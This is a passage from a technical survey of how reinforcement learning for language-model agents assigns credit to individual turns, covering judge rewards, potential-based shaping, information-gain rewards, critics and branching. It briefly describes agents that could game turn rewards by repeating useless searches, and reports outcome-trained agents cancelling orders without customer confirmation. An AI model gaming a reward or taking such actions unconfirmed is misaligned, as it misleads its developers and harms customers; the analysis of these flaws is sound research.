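| GRPO with TARL | 53.9 | 30.4 |
| GRPO with TARL and mathematics | 57.4 | 33.9 |

The retail test has 115 tasks, so the 2.6-point gain from the judge alone amounts to three tasks. Using mathematics problems without the judge gave results close to those of ordinary GRPO. Using both looks more promising than using either alone, but the test is small.

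Tan and colleagues also tried giving each score as a reward at its own turn, using PPO. Training became unstable, and training reward fell below that of ordinary PPO. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, had found that per-turn rewards made training more stable. A wrong score does less damage when it is only one part of a total, and Tan and colleagues suspect that their per-turn version depended too much on the judge being right about every turn.

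Judging during the conversation worked even worse. In another experiment, a model compared the agent's actions with the correct calls while the agent acted. When it found a mistake, it interrupted the agent's reasoning with a sentence suggesting that the agent try again. The interruptions destabilized training and made the results worse.

### CriticSearch: good and bad searches

In *CriticSearch*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a judge to train agents that answer questions with a search engine. The judge reads the question, the agent's full attempt and the correct answer, and then labels each search as good or bad. Its instructions define a good search as one that contributes to the answer or provides partly useful information, and a bad search as one that is redundant, misleading or in the wrong direction. The judge explains its assessment and ends with a list of scores, one per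 search, such as 1, 0, 0, 1.

The training code divides each score by the number of good searches and combines it with the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage $\hat{A}$:

$$\hat{A}_t = 0.25\,\frac{g_t}{\sum_u g_u} + 0.75\,\hat{A},$$

where $g_t$ is 1 for a good search and 0 for a bad one. For the list 1, 0, 0, 1, each good search gets a share of 0.5:

| Advantage of the attempt | Good search | Bad search |
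|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.875 | +0.75 |
| 0 | +0.125 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.625 | −0.75 |

So in most groups with mixed results, the outcome still determines whether a search becomes more or less likely, and the judge only changes by how much. The judge matters most when the outcome gives no signal. The good searches share a fixed total, so an agent can't raise it by adding more of them.

The judge was no larger than the agent. With 7-billion-parameter models for both, the agent answered an average of 38.4% of questions correctly across four datasets, compared with 35.3% when trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only run collapsed after about 400 steps, while the run with the judge kept improving.

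Zhang, Huang and colleagues then removed the correct answer from the judge's prompt. The average fell to 36.6%, still above the result without a judge. Most of this drop comes from Bamboogle, a dataset of only 125 questions, where accuracy fell from 47.2% to 41.6%. On HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, the agent did slightly better when the judge's prompt left out the answer.

They also conclude that a larger judge trains a better agent. This holds for their 3-billion-parameter agent, whose average rose from 34.3% to 36.5%. For the 7-billion-parameter agent, the larger judge improved results on three datasets but lowered accuracy on Bamboogle to 40.8%, which brought the average down from 38.4% to 37.7%.

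To measure the judges' accuracy directly, Zhang, Huang and colleagues asked 12 people to rate the searches in 20 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores matched their ratings about 80% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter judge's scores matched them about as often as scores based on ten new continuations from each search. Scoring every search by the attempt's final outcome produced the fewest matches.

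A judge that agrees with people can still assign credit wrongly, because people can also misjudge how a search affected the result. In one published example, the agent must name a rock band from Oxford that reached number 5 in the UK charts. The first search returns a page that describes Radiohead as the city's most notable act, so the agent looks up Radiohead before it tries Supergrass, the correct answer. A judge with access to the answer could label the Radiohead search a wrong direction, even though it was a reasonable next step.

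*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the judge a smaller role, partly for this reason. The judge only selects a part of the attempt that looks decisive, and new continuations from that point determine the credit.

### Which signal best tracks success

A turn reward is useful only if attempts that collect more of it tend to succeed. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this for three kinds of reward on simulated websites. The first rewarded visible changes on the page, such as clicks and edits to forms. The second was a judge's estimate of partial completion, based on the displayed page. The third checked records in the website's database and the current session to see which task conditions the agent had met.

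This third signal enters their training reward as

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[\text{task complete}] + 0.5\,\big(\Psi(s_{t+1}) - \Psi(s_t)\big) - 0.2\,e_t - 0.01.$$

Here $\Psi$ is the weighted share of conditions that currently hold, and $e_t$ is 1 if the environment rejects an attempted change to the database. The last term is a small penalty for every step.

One task is to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The conditions are that the agent has visited the product's page, the price is low enough, the right product is in the cart, the checkout form is valid and the order has gone through. If all five have equal weight, putting the mouse in the cart gives a reward of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.09, and taking it out gives −0.11.

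In an early version of this website, the "Add to cart" button changed the page but didn't update the cart's record in the database. The formula would subtract 0.01 for clicking it. A reward for visible changes would credit the click, and a model judge given only the page might credit it too.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues collected attempts from partly trained agents and compared each signal's final score with whether the attempt had succeeded. The database signal tracked success best, followed by the judge and then visible changes. About 70% of attempts with a database score of 0.7 succeeded. Visible changes gave high scores to many failed attempts because agents clicked and typed without meeting the conditions. The judge made fewer such errors but overestimated progress when the page looked right and the hidden records were wrong.

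The comparison favours the database signal in two ways. The signal's conditions come from the same definition of success it is meant to predict, so some agreement is built in. The judge's input was also limited to the displayed page, whereas TARL's judge receives the correct tool calls as well.

The experiment also measures prediction and does not include agents trained on each of the three signals. In a separate experiment, agents trained with the database signal succeeded on 58.7% of new tasks, compared with 42.6% for agents trained without it.

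### Turns that checks cannot score

Most automatic checks apply to tool calls and database records, so they measure little about the agent's messages to the customer. In SpeechGym, a spoken turn gets no reward of its own, and its return comes only from later rewards. Suppose the agent asks a caller to spell a name and then makes two successful tool calls. The return from the question is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.99² × 0.1, or about 0.20. A pointless question followed by the same two tool calls would have the same return.

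Agents can still learn to ask useful questions from such training. Fan and colleagues found that their agent learned to ask callers to spell their names, although the reward had no term for this. Tan and colleagues, however, observed that models trained on outcomes became overconfident and cancelled orders without asking the customer to confirm. A program that compares tool calls with a list of correct ones can't detect a missing question, because the list contains no questions.

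A judge can check for a confirmation that the written policy requires, but it is harder to score a clarifying question that no rule requires. Suppose a customer asks for "the later flight" and there are two later flights. The assistant asks which one the customer means, gets an answer and books it correctly. The question raised the chance of success by at most 5 percentage points if the assistant would otherwise have guessed right 95% of the time, but it could have added up to 50 if the assistant would have guessed right only half the time. The conversation can be identical in both cases, so a judge cannot tell from the transcript which one applies, even if it knows the correct booking and reads every later turn.

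## Rewarding a turn for raising the chance of success

One way to credit a clarifying question for how much it helped is to set its reward to the estimated chance of success after the turn minus the estimate before it.

Take the earlier question about a rock band from Oxford that reached number 5 in the UK charts. Suppose that an agent makes three searches, and that its chance of answering correctly is 0.2 at the start:

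| Search | Estimate before | Estimate after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands from Oxford | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Radiohead's chart positions | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Supergrass's chart positions | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 |

The rewards sum to 0.7, the last estimate minus the first. The estimates in between cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. If the agent repeats its first search and finds nothing new, the estimate stays the same and the reward is zero. SpeechGym's bonus of 0.1 per successful call would have rewarded the repeat. The agent also can't raise its total reward by getting lost and then recovering, since the loss and the gain are equal.

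### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the theory behind such rewards in 1999, under the name potential-based reward shaping. A potential $\Phi(s)$ is a number assigned to each state, such as an estimated chance of success. Each turn then earns an extra reward of

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over an episode of $T$ turns, the discounted extra rewards add up to

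$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} F_t = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

The starting state $s_1$ is the same whatever the agent does. If the potential of the final state is always zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_1)$ for every possible episode. The expected return of every policy shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same, even if the potential is a poor estimate of success.

In the example, the total of 0.7 depends on the last estimate, so without the condition on the final state, an agent could earn more by ending its search at a higher estimate. To restore the guarantee, the last estimate, 0.9, must be subtracted from the reward for the turn in which the agent answers. The reward for that turn is then 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for a correct answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. The total for the whole episode is 0.8 or −0.2, which is the outcome reward minus 0.2 in both cases.

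Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, apply this to search agents. Their estimator is a frozen copy of the agent, and the potential is the log-probability that this copy gives to any accepted answer after reading the history so far. They scale the potential by a constant $\alpha$, set it to zero at the end and use no discounting. The return from turn $t$ becomes

$$G'_t = G_t - \alpha\,\Phi(s_t).$$

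The extra term depends on the state but not the action, so it works like a baseline. This helps because GRPO's own baseline no longer matches the state after the first turn, while a good potential provides a new baseline at every turn.

Shaping has no effect if GRPO adds up all the rewards in each attempt, because every total shifts by the same $-\alpha\Phi(s_1)$ and subtracting the group's average removes the shift. Eight failed attempts, for example, still have identical total rewards. Xie and colleagues instead used PPO, which can use the reward at each turn. In their experiments, PPO with outcome rewards drifted late in training and GRPO collapsed, while PPO with shaped rewards reached a high accuracy and stayed there.

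### IGPO and A2TGPO: comparing gains within a group

To tell eight failed attempts apart, a method has to reward something besides the outcome. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), do this by leaving the last estimate in the total. Their estimator is the model in training. After each search, the training code adds the known answer to the history, as if the agent had just decided to give it, and calculates its probability. For an answer $y$ with $L$ tokens, the estimate is

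$$p(s) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid s, y_{<j})\Big),$$

the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The reward for a search is the increase in $p$. This takes very little computation, because the model only scores text and writes nothing new. The turn in which the agent answers earns the outcome reward, which measures how many words its answer shares with the correct one.

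Before normalization, the total for an attempt is the outcome reward plus the rise in $p$ from the first state to the last search. An agent can therefore earn reward for finding good evidence even if it then answers wrongly. This gives failed groups a training signal, but the best policy for the combined reward is no longer guaranteed to be the best for the outcome reward alone.

Group normalization changes the incentives further. IGPO subtracts the group's average gain $m$ from the gain of each search, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and sums from each turn to the end. From the first turn, an attempt with $n$ searches collects

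$$\frac{p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{start}} - n\,m}{\sigma},$$

so the number of searches now affects the total. Suppose that one attempt makes the three searches above, and another makes the same three plus a repeat that finds nothing new. The seven gains have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.245. The first attempt collects +0.41 and the second −0.41, although both raised the estimate from 0.2 to 0.9.

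Each search is scored against the average gain in its group, so whether a useless search is penalized depends on the group. On a hard question where most searches mislead the agent and the average gain is −0.1, a search that changes nothing earns a positive score. The agent could then raise its total score by repeating the same search.

In Wang, Dai and colleagues' experiments, the weaker model benefited most. The 3-billion-parameter model's average score was 32.3 with outcome rewards alone, 34.6 with search rewards alone and 48.9 with both, so most of the improvement came from combining them. They also removed the final answers from attempts that both kinds of training had got right, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to work out each answer from the remaining reasoning. For 7-billion-parameter agents, it succeeded on 92% of IGPO's attempts and 89% of GRPO's. This suggests that adding search rewards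 did not worsen the reasoning behind correct answers.

*A2TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) found that IGPO did worse than plain GRPO on questions that require several facts, with a 4-billion-parameter model averaging 44.9% and 46.0% respectively. Its tests used an older form of IGPO, which normalizes the search gains and the outcome reward together. Wang, Dai and colleagues found that this form does worse than their final version, but only by 1.5 points on the 7-billion-parameter model. The two groups also used different models, search engines and measures of accuracy, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

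One problem that Chen, Zong and colleagues identify is that the first search tends to bring the largest gain, because the agent starts with no evidence. Pooling all turns makes first searches look unusually good and later ones unusually bad. A2TGPO therefore compares each gain only with gains at the same position in other attempts at the same question:

$$\hat{g}_{i,t} = \frac{g_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}_t}{\mathrm{std}_t}.$$

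It then adds up the gains from each turn onward and divides by the square root of their number, which keeps early turns from getting larger values just because more turns follow them. It then adds the normalized outcome reward. Comparison by position raised the average from 44.9% to 46.3%, dividing by the square root raised it to 46.7%, and a clipping range that varies with each turn's gain raised it to 48.1%.

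The gains still don't cancel, because each is divided by the standard deviation for its position. If the standard deviation is 0.3 at turn 1 and 0.1 at turn 3, an attempt that loses 0.1 at turn 1 and regains it at turn 3 gets a total of −0.33 + 1 = +0.67 (ignoring the means and the square root), even though it made no progress overall.

### TRACE: looking a few turns ahead

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents on episodes of up to 60 tool calls. It gives turn rewards a small weight and adds them to the outcome advantage without normalizing them across the group.

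Their estimator is a frozen copy of the model from before training. It calculates $\bar\ell$, the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, which is zero when the answer is certain and negative otherwise. The remaining gap after $k$ tool calls is $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1$, and the reward for the next call is

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

A call that halves the gap gets a reward of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however large the gap was. Narrowing it from 5.1 to 5.0 gets 0.02, while narrowing it from 0.2 to 0.1 gets 0.69. A plain difference in log-probability would give both steps the same reward. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions with a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter agent scored 32.4% with plain differences and 35.5% with log-ratios, each in a single training run.

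These one-step rewards cancel just as before, but they can miss delayed effects. A search may return only a list of links, and the answer becomes more probable only when the agent opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore give each turn a weighted average of the next three changes, including its own:

$$c_k = \frac{\delta_k + 0.8\,\delta_{k+1} + 0.64\,\delta_{k+2}}{2.44}.$$

Near the end of an episode, the average covers fewer turns, and these turns also receive part of the outcome advantage. Applying this average to the gains in the Oxford example gives 0.22, 0.17 and 0.50, which sum to 0.89 instead of 0.7. The Radiohead search now gets a positive reward because the next search went well. A pointless repeated search just before a productive one would also get a positive reward.

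Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they give up exact cancellation to get this delayed credit. Short windows scored 34.7% and 35.6%, compared with 30.0% for an agent trained with outcome rewards alone. The longest window they tried scored 28.9%.

### When the estimator changes during training

IGPO's estimates change as the model learns. If a search raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.9, its reward is 0.7. If the model later learns to assign that answer a probability of 0.8 from memory, the reward for the same search falls to 0.1. Within a batch, the estimator is fixed and the gains from each turn still sum to the total change in probability, but the value of a search relative to the outcome reward changes during training.

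Proper shaping tolerates such changes better. Xie and colleagues periodically replace their frozen copy with a newer one. Each replacement changes the potential, but the best policy stays the same as long as every episode uses a single potential that ends at zero. The critic still takes time to adjust, and Xie and colleagues saw returns shift slightly after each replacement.

TRACE never updates its estimator, so its estimates could become less relevant as the agent improves. Tao and colleagues tested this by scoring with a checkpoint from step 200 instead of the initial model. Accuracy was 36.1% with the later checkpoint and 35.6% with the initial model, a difference too small to mean much in single runs.

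### Turn rewards that are not differences

*TAMTRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities differently, to judge how well a model updates its memory. The model reads a long document in parts, rewrites a short memory after each one, and answers a question from the final memory alone. The estimator, or teacher, is the same model, but the training code removes all irrelevant passages from its input. If the teacher gives the new memory a high probability, the model has probably kept what matters and ignored the rest.

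The training code averages the teacher's probabilities over the tokens of the memory, rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies by the outcome:

$$r_t = \hat{p}_t \cdot R, \qquad R \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Two memory updates with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 earn those amounts if the final answer is correct, and nothing if it is wrong. A group of attempts that all fail therefore still provides no training signal, but a group that all succeed now does. A turn that leaves the memory unchanged can also earn a high reward, which makes sense here because an irrelevant passage should not change the memory.

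Multiplying the two rewards worked much better than adding them. With addition, the average over seven tests fell from 39.3% to 19.2% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and from 43.2% to 38.0% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. *TAMTRL* attributes this to conflicting objectives and the different sizes of the two rewards.

Implicit rewards need no answer to score against. As Tao and colleagues describe it, Yuan and colleagues derived such a reward in 2024 from the ratio between two models' probabilities for the same text. For a turn $a_t$, it is

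$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $\pi_\phi$ is a scoring model and $\beta$ sets the scale. Developers train the scoring model so that these rewards add up to more in successful attempts than in failed ones. A turn that is twice as probable under the scoring model as under the reference earns $0.69\beta$, and a turn that is equally probable under both earns zero. iStar and ITPO apply this idea to whole turns. The training data only has to show which attempts succeeded, so nothing in it directly confirms that the total is divided correctly among the turns.

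The other methods all require a correct answer, and TAMTRL also requires labels for the relevant passages. The table compares each with training on outcomes alone:

| Method | What developers must know | Model and test | Outcome only | With turn rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIPS | Accepted answers | Qwen2.5-7B, seven question sets | 37.3 (PPO) | 41.7 |
| IGPO | Correct answer | Qwen2.5-7B, seven question sets | 51.9 | 60.2 |
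| A2TGPO | Correct answer | Qwen3-4B, four multi-fact question sets | 46.0 | 48.1 |
| TRACE | Short correct answer | Qwen3-30B-A3B, BrowseComp-Plus | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| TAMTRL | Correct answer and relevant passages | Qwen3-1.7B, seven long-text tests | 40.2 | 43.2 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests and accuracy measures differ. IGPO's scores, for example, include partial credit.

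### What a higher estimate can miss

This kind of reward requires a known answer, which rules out many tasks. Tao and colleagues doubt that the probability of a correct output would measure progress well when the output is a change to several code files, or when a user's preferences are vague. The flight change has a similar problem because the customer may accept any of several flights.

*InfoPO* rewards a turn when the resulting feedback changes what the agent is likely to do next, so it doesn't need a known correct answer. For example, if a customer's reply to "Which later flight?" changes the booking call the agent is likely to make, the question earns a reward. But a misleading reply can change the agent's actions as much as a helpful one.

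A wrong or ambiguous reference answer also does more damage when it affects every turn. Wang, Dai and colleagues found that IGPO did worse than GRPO on about 3.6% of test questions, and traced some of these failures to questions that lacked a necessary condition.

Even with a correct answer, the estimator can misjudge progress. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, an agent had to count how many of three women shared a surname. It searched an incomplete web page for "Bush", found no match and eventually answered 0 instead of 2. The failed search got a reward of −4.05. Checking the page was reasonable, but the agent was wrong to treat a missing name as evidence. The estimate fell as soon as the search found nothing, so the frozen model may have made the same mistake. Across 830 attempts, the sum of the log-ratio rewards had a correlation of 0.71 with whether the answer was correct, which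 is strong but still allows for many such errors.

Some of the benefit of turn rewards may have little to do with the information they carry. *CIGPO* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which, by step 200, the rewards within each group were identical and the update was zero. It suggests that turn rewards help mainly by restoring variation, and that a simpler signal might work as well. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, however, variation alone was not enough. They also gave agents turn rewards based on simple rules, such as whether a tool call was correct. With GRPO, these rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 28.5% to 30.4% but lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's from 30.9% to 26.4%. With PPO, they lowered both models' averages.

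Finally, a turn can raise the estimate without deserving much credit. In another example from Tao and colleagues, the agent began by pasting the whole question into the search engine, which earned +6.39, almost all of the attempt's reward. But if nearly every attempt starts with the same search, it deserves little credit, like the routine booking lookup in the flight change. A2TGPO's comparison by position corrects for this at the first turn, where all attempts share the same history and an ordinary search earns about zero. By the second turn the histories differ, so a larger gain may reflect a better search or just a better starting point.

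## Estimating each turn's share of the final outcome

For many tasks, developers can check whether an attempt succeeded but have no correct answer to compare each turn with, so they have to infer each turn's contribution from the outcomes. They can train a critic to predict success at each turn, compare attempts that passed through the same state, or identify actions that were unusually common in successful attempts.

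### Critics that predict once per turn

ArCHer, the 2024 method that treats each turn as one high-level action, uses a critic with two parts, one that predicts $V(s)$ for the current state and one that predicts $Q(s,a)$ for a particular reply. Zhou and colleagues store all the agent's past turns and train the second part towards the target

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

Training moves $V$ towards the average of $Q$ over replies that the current model writes in the same state. In the flight change example, asking for confirmation raises the expected return from 0.6 to 0.8, so $Q$'s target for asking is 0.8 and the advantage is 0.2. This advantage is the reward for the reply, and ordinary single-turn training uses it to adjust the probabilities of the reply's tokens.

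ArCHer needs only one recorded turn to compute each training target, so it can reuse data from older versions of the model, which PPO discards. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on Twenty Questions, in which the agent has to guess one of 157 words and loses a point for every turn without a correct guess. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17, and ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. The researchers measured this gap with a model of about 100 million parameters on a task with a reward at every turn, so it may not hold for larger models that receive only an outcome reward.

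Zhou and colleagues also showed that predicting once per turn lowers the bound on a critic's worst-case error. The bound for a critic that predicts at every token is larger by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a reply. When $L = 64$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the factor is 7.6.

In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply turn-level prediction to PPO. Their critic takes the history up to the end of the latest tool result or user message and predicts the return from that point on. It is trained on returns from fresh attempts. They argue that token-level critics struggle because each new state adds one token within a reply but a whole block of outside text between replies, and a critic trained on both kinds of change tends towards an average value. On WebShop and Sokoban, GRPO often collapsed abruptly, PPO was more stable, and turn-level PPO performed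 best.

A turn-level critic still gives every token in a reply the same credit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one critic with two outputs, a prediction for each turn and a prediction for each token. They combine the two advantages as

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\big(A^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \bar{A}^{\text{token}}_k\big),$$

where $k$ is the turn, $j$ is the token and the bar marks the average over the reply. Suppose that a reply has a turn advantage of 0.2 and three tokens with advantages of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. With $\alpha = 1$, the tokens get 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. Their average is still 0.2, so the turn prediction decides how much credit the reply gets and the token predictions only divide it up.

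This combination had a higher average success rate than either kind of advantage alone on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Chen, Yang and colleagues also got better results when the critic kept only the first 2 of the model's 28 layers than when it kept all 28, and this cut the critic's computing time by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop. They used values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 3 on different tasks, so the best balance between turns and tokens seems to vary.

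### A critic that has the solution

During training, a critic can also use information the agent won't have later. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2025) applies this to a programming task. The agent receives a vague description of a Python function and can exchange up to 10 messages with a simulated colleague, who has the reference code. It gets a reward of 1 if its function passes 10 hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

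The critic receives the reference code $c$ along with the conversation. If the code treats negative numbers as a special case, for example, the critic has the information it needs to value a question about negative numbers. Its training data consists of pairs of earlier attempts at the same task, one with a higher final reward than the other. Training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t A_\theta(s^+_t, a^+_t, c) - \beta \sum_t A_\theta(s^-_t, a^-_t, c)\Big),$$

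where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the plus and minus signs mark the better and worse attempt. This pushes the total advantage of the better attempt above that of the worse one. The advantage of a turn is the log-ratio between two models' probabilities, as in implicit rewards, averaged over the tokens of the reply.

To train the agent, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues sample 16 possible replies at each turn and rank them by the critic's advantage. They then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a reply from the top half more likely relative to one from the bottom half. The results for an 8-billion-parameter model were:

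| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference code | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL with a separate numerical output for the critic | 36.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

Using a critic without the reference code gave worse results than using no critic. When the critic did not average its prediction over tokens, the agent's replies became shorter and shorter, and it solved only 3.6% of tasks. The method also needs enough data to train the critic, and with 3,000 attempts it did worse than DPO on whole attempts. As with other implicit rewards, the loss compares only the totals of whole attempts.

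### Comparing turns that start from the same state

GRPO compares whole attempts because they start from the same task. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), or GiGPO, applies the same comparison within attempts. After collecting a group of attempts, the training code finds states that occur more than once and compares the actions that the agent took from each. The final advantage, as *State2State* (2026) writes it, is

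$$A(a_t) = A^E + \omega A^S(a_t),$$

where $A^E$ is the usual GRPO advantage of the whole attempt and $A^S$ compares the return from this action with the other returns from the same state.

Suppose an agent shopping for a mouse opens the wrong product from a results page, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. The agent has then visited the results page twice. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for the purchase, the return is $0.95^3$, or about 0.86, from the wrong choice and 0.95 from the right one. If no other attempt visits the page, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these returns into −1 and +1. GRPO alone would reinforce both choices equally.

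The comparison requires no new attempts and no critic. But it only reuses existing outcomes, so it doesn't help if every attempt in the group fails. It also needs a rule for deciding when two states are the same, as *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. A rule that compares only the visible page would treat an agent with the right mouse in its cart the same as one with an empty cart.

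A stricter rule leaves many states with no match. This is especially likely in conversation, where two customers rarely give the same replies in the same words. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (ProxMO), therefore compare each state with the states at the same turn in all other attempts at the task, and give similar ones more weight:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}_{ij}/0.1)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}_{ik}/0.1)}, \qquad A^S_i = R_i - \sum_j w_{ij} R_j.$$

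Here $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how many distinctive words two states share, and $R$ is the return from that turn onward. In an example group of eight attempts, only attempt $i$ succeeds and returns are not discounted. If one other state has a similarity of 0.9 and the remaining six have 0.3, attempt $i$ has a weight of 0.73 in its own baseline and the close match has 0.27, so the step advantage is 0.27. If all seven other states have a similarity of 0.3, attempt $i$ has a weight of 0.99 and its advantage is below 0.01. Soft matching therefore uses near matches, but a state unlike any other still gets almost no turn credit.

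Fang, Lin and colleagues tested the methods on a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.8% | 67.2% |
| GiGPO | 89.5% | 74.8% |
| ProxMO | 94.5% | 76.5% |

Part of ProxMO's gain also comes from giving more weight to successes on hard tasks and less to failures on easy ones. On ALFWorld, with a smaller model, removing soft matching hurt performance more than removing this weighting. Counting shared words added only about 1% to the training time, but it can miss important details. For example, a conversation about a flight on 3 May and one about a flight on 13 May share nearly all their words, even if the customer asked for only one of those dates.

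### Branching from a shared history

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, explain why turns from different states are not a fair baseline for each other. If $\mu$ is the average outcome across all attempts, the advantage of an attempt before normalization has three parts:

$$R - \mu = \underbrace{R - Q(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{later events}} + \underbrace{A(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{this turn}} + \underbrace{V(s_t) - \mu}_{\text{starting point}}.$$

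In the airline example, the assistant's search for the wrong day lowers its chance of success from 60% to 5%. Correcting the date raises the chance to 50%, but the attempt still fails. Later events contribute −0.5, the correction +0.45 and the poor starting point −0.55. The sum is −0.6, even though the correction was a good turn.

The starting-point term is the error in GRPO's outdated baseline. It averages out over many attempts, but in a single group of eight it can easily outweigh the turn's effect. The most direct remedy is to return to the same state several times and try different actions.

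*Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that makes two searches for a document. In the usual design, the agent makes 16 independent attempts. In the branched design, it makes four first searches and follows each with four different second searches. Both searches earn a reward for ranking the right document highly, but the first search's reward counts half as much as the second's.

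Suppose one first search earns 0.6, and the four second searches that follow it earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each second search is compared with the mean of the four, so the reward for the first search, which all four share, cancels. The differences from the mean are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. The value of the first search is half its own reward plus the average of the second rewards, or 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. An independent attempt would estimate this value from a single second search, and could get anything from 0.5 to 1.1.

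Branching made training much more stable, while training with the independent design collapsed. Branching also uses fewer searches here, 20 per question instead of 32. But it explores fewer ways to begin, because the agent tries only 4 first searches instead of 16.

Li, Cao and colleagues extend branching to every turn of longer attempts. Their method, RTPO, records one attempt and then returns to each of its turns, where the agent writes several new replies and continues each one to the end. Training starts with the last turn and works backwards. When it reaches turn 3, the agent has already been trained on turn 4, so a good action at turn 3 is less likely to fail because of a later mistake.

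They report improvements of 21.5% over methods that give a whole attempt one advantage and 10.8% over other turn-level methods. But the number of turns the agent has to take grows quickly. Sampling seven new replies at each of 40 turns, and running every continuation to turn 40, takes about 5,700 turns, compared with 320 for eight independent attempts.

### Looking back from successful attempts

If an action is more common in successful attempts than in attempts overall, it probably helped. Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues formalized in 2019, uses this idea. As *GraphHCA* (2026) describes it, credit depends on a ratio between two probabilities: how likely the action is given the outcome, and how likely it is under the policy. When the outcome is success or failure, the ratio for success is

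$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Suppose the airline assistant asks for confirmation half the time. It succeeds 80% of the time when it asks and 40% when it doesn't, or 60% overall. Two thirds of successful attempts then include the question, so the ratio is 0.67 / 0.5, or about 1.33. The advantage of asking is $V$ × (ratio − 1), which is 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.2. A perfect critic would give the same value.

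The first probability is hard to estimate because a language model rarely writes exactly the same reply twice. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduced HCAPO, which uses the model itself to make the estimate. The model receives information about how the attempt ended and reassesses its earlier actions, so the method needs no critic or other external model. However, small models may reason poorly about their past actions, and the added information makes the input unlike anything the agent normally receives.

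Jiang and colleagues, who analysed GRPO's outdated baseline, instead let similar turns share evidence. If every reply in a batch is unique, the ratio for each reply depends only on whether its own attempt succeeded, which GRPO already uses. Their method converts each turn and its history into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then finds a scoring function $v$ that solves

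$$\max_v\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{successful}}[v] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[v] \quad \text{with} \quad |v(x) - v(y)| \le \lVert x - y \rVert.$$

The score must be high near turns from successful attempts, but the condition on the right limits the difference between two points' scores to the distance between them. Two wordings of the same question therefore get similar scores. If $D$ is the largest distance between any two points, the variance of the scores is at most $D^2/4$, whereas the variance of the exact ratio can be arbitrarily large. This condition introduces some bias, because similar texts can have very different consequences.

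The developers can take successful turns from the current batch or from a fixed set collected before training. The fixed set provides a signal even when every current attempt fails. In the question-answering task where GRPO and PPO both averaged about 40%, the fixed set raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 43.9%. Results also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A smaller model improved steadily even when the developers trained it on these scores alone, without the outcome advantage.

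The score still doesn't isolate the turn's contribution, because it applies to the turn and its history together. A routine reply can score well because the conversation was already going well.

### When the data can identify credit

Zhang states two propositions about when a credit estimate measures what a turn caused. The first, which covers branching, is that if a developer restores the exact state before a turn and continues in the same way after the original action and the alternative, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of credit.

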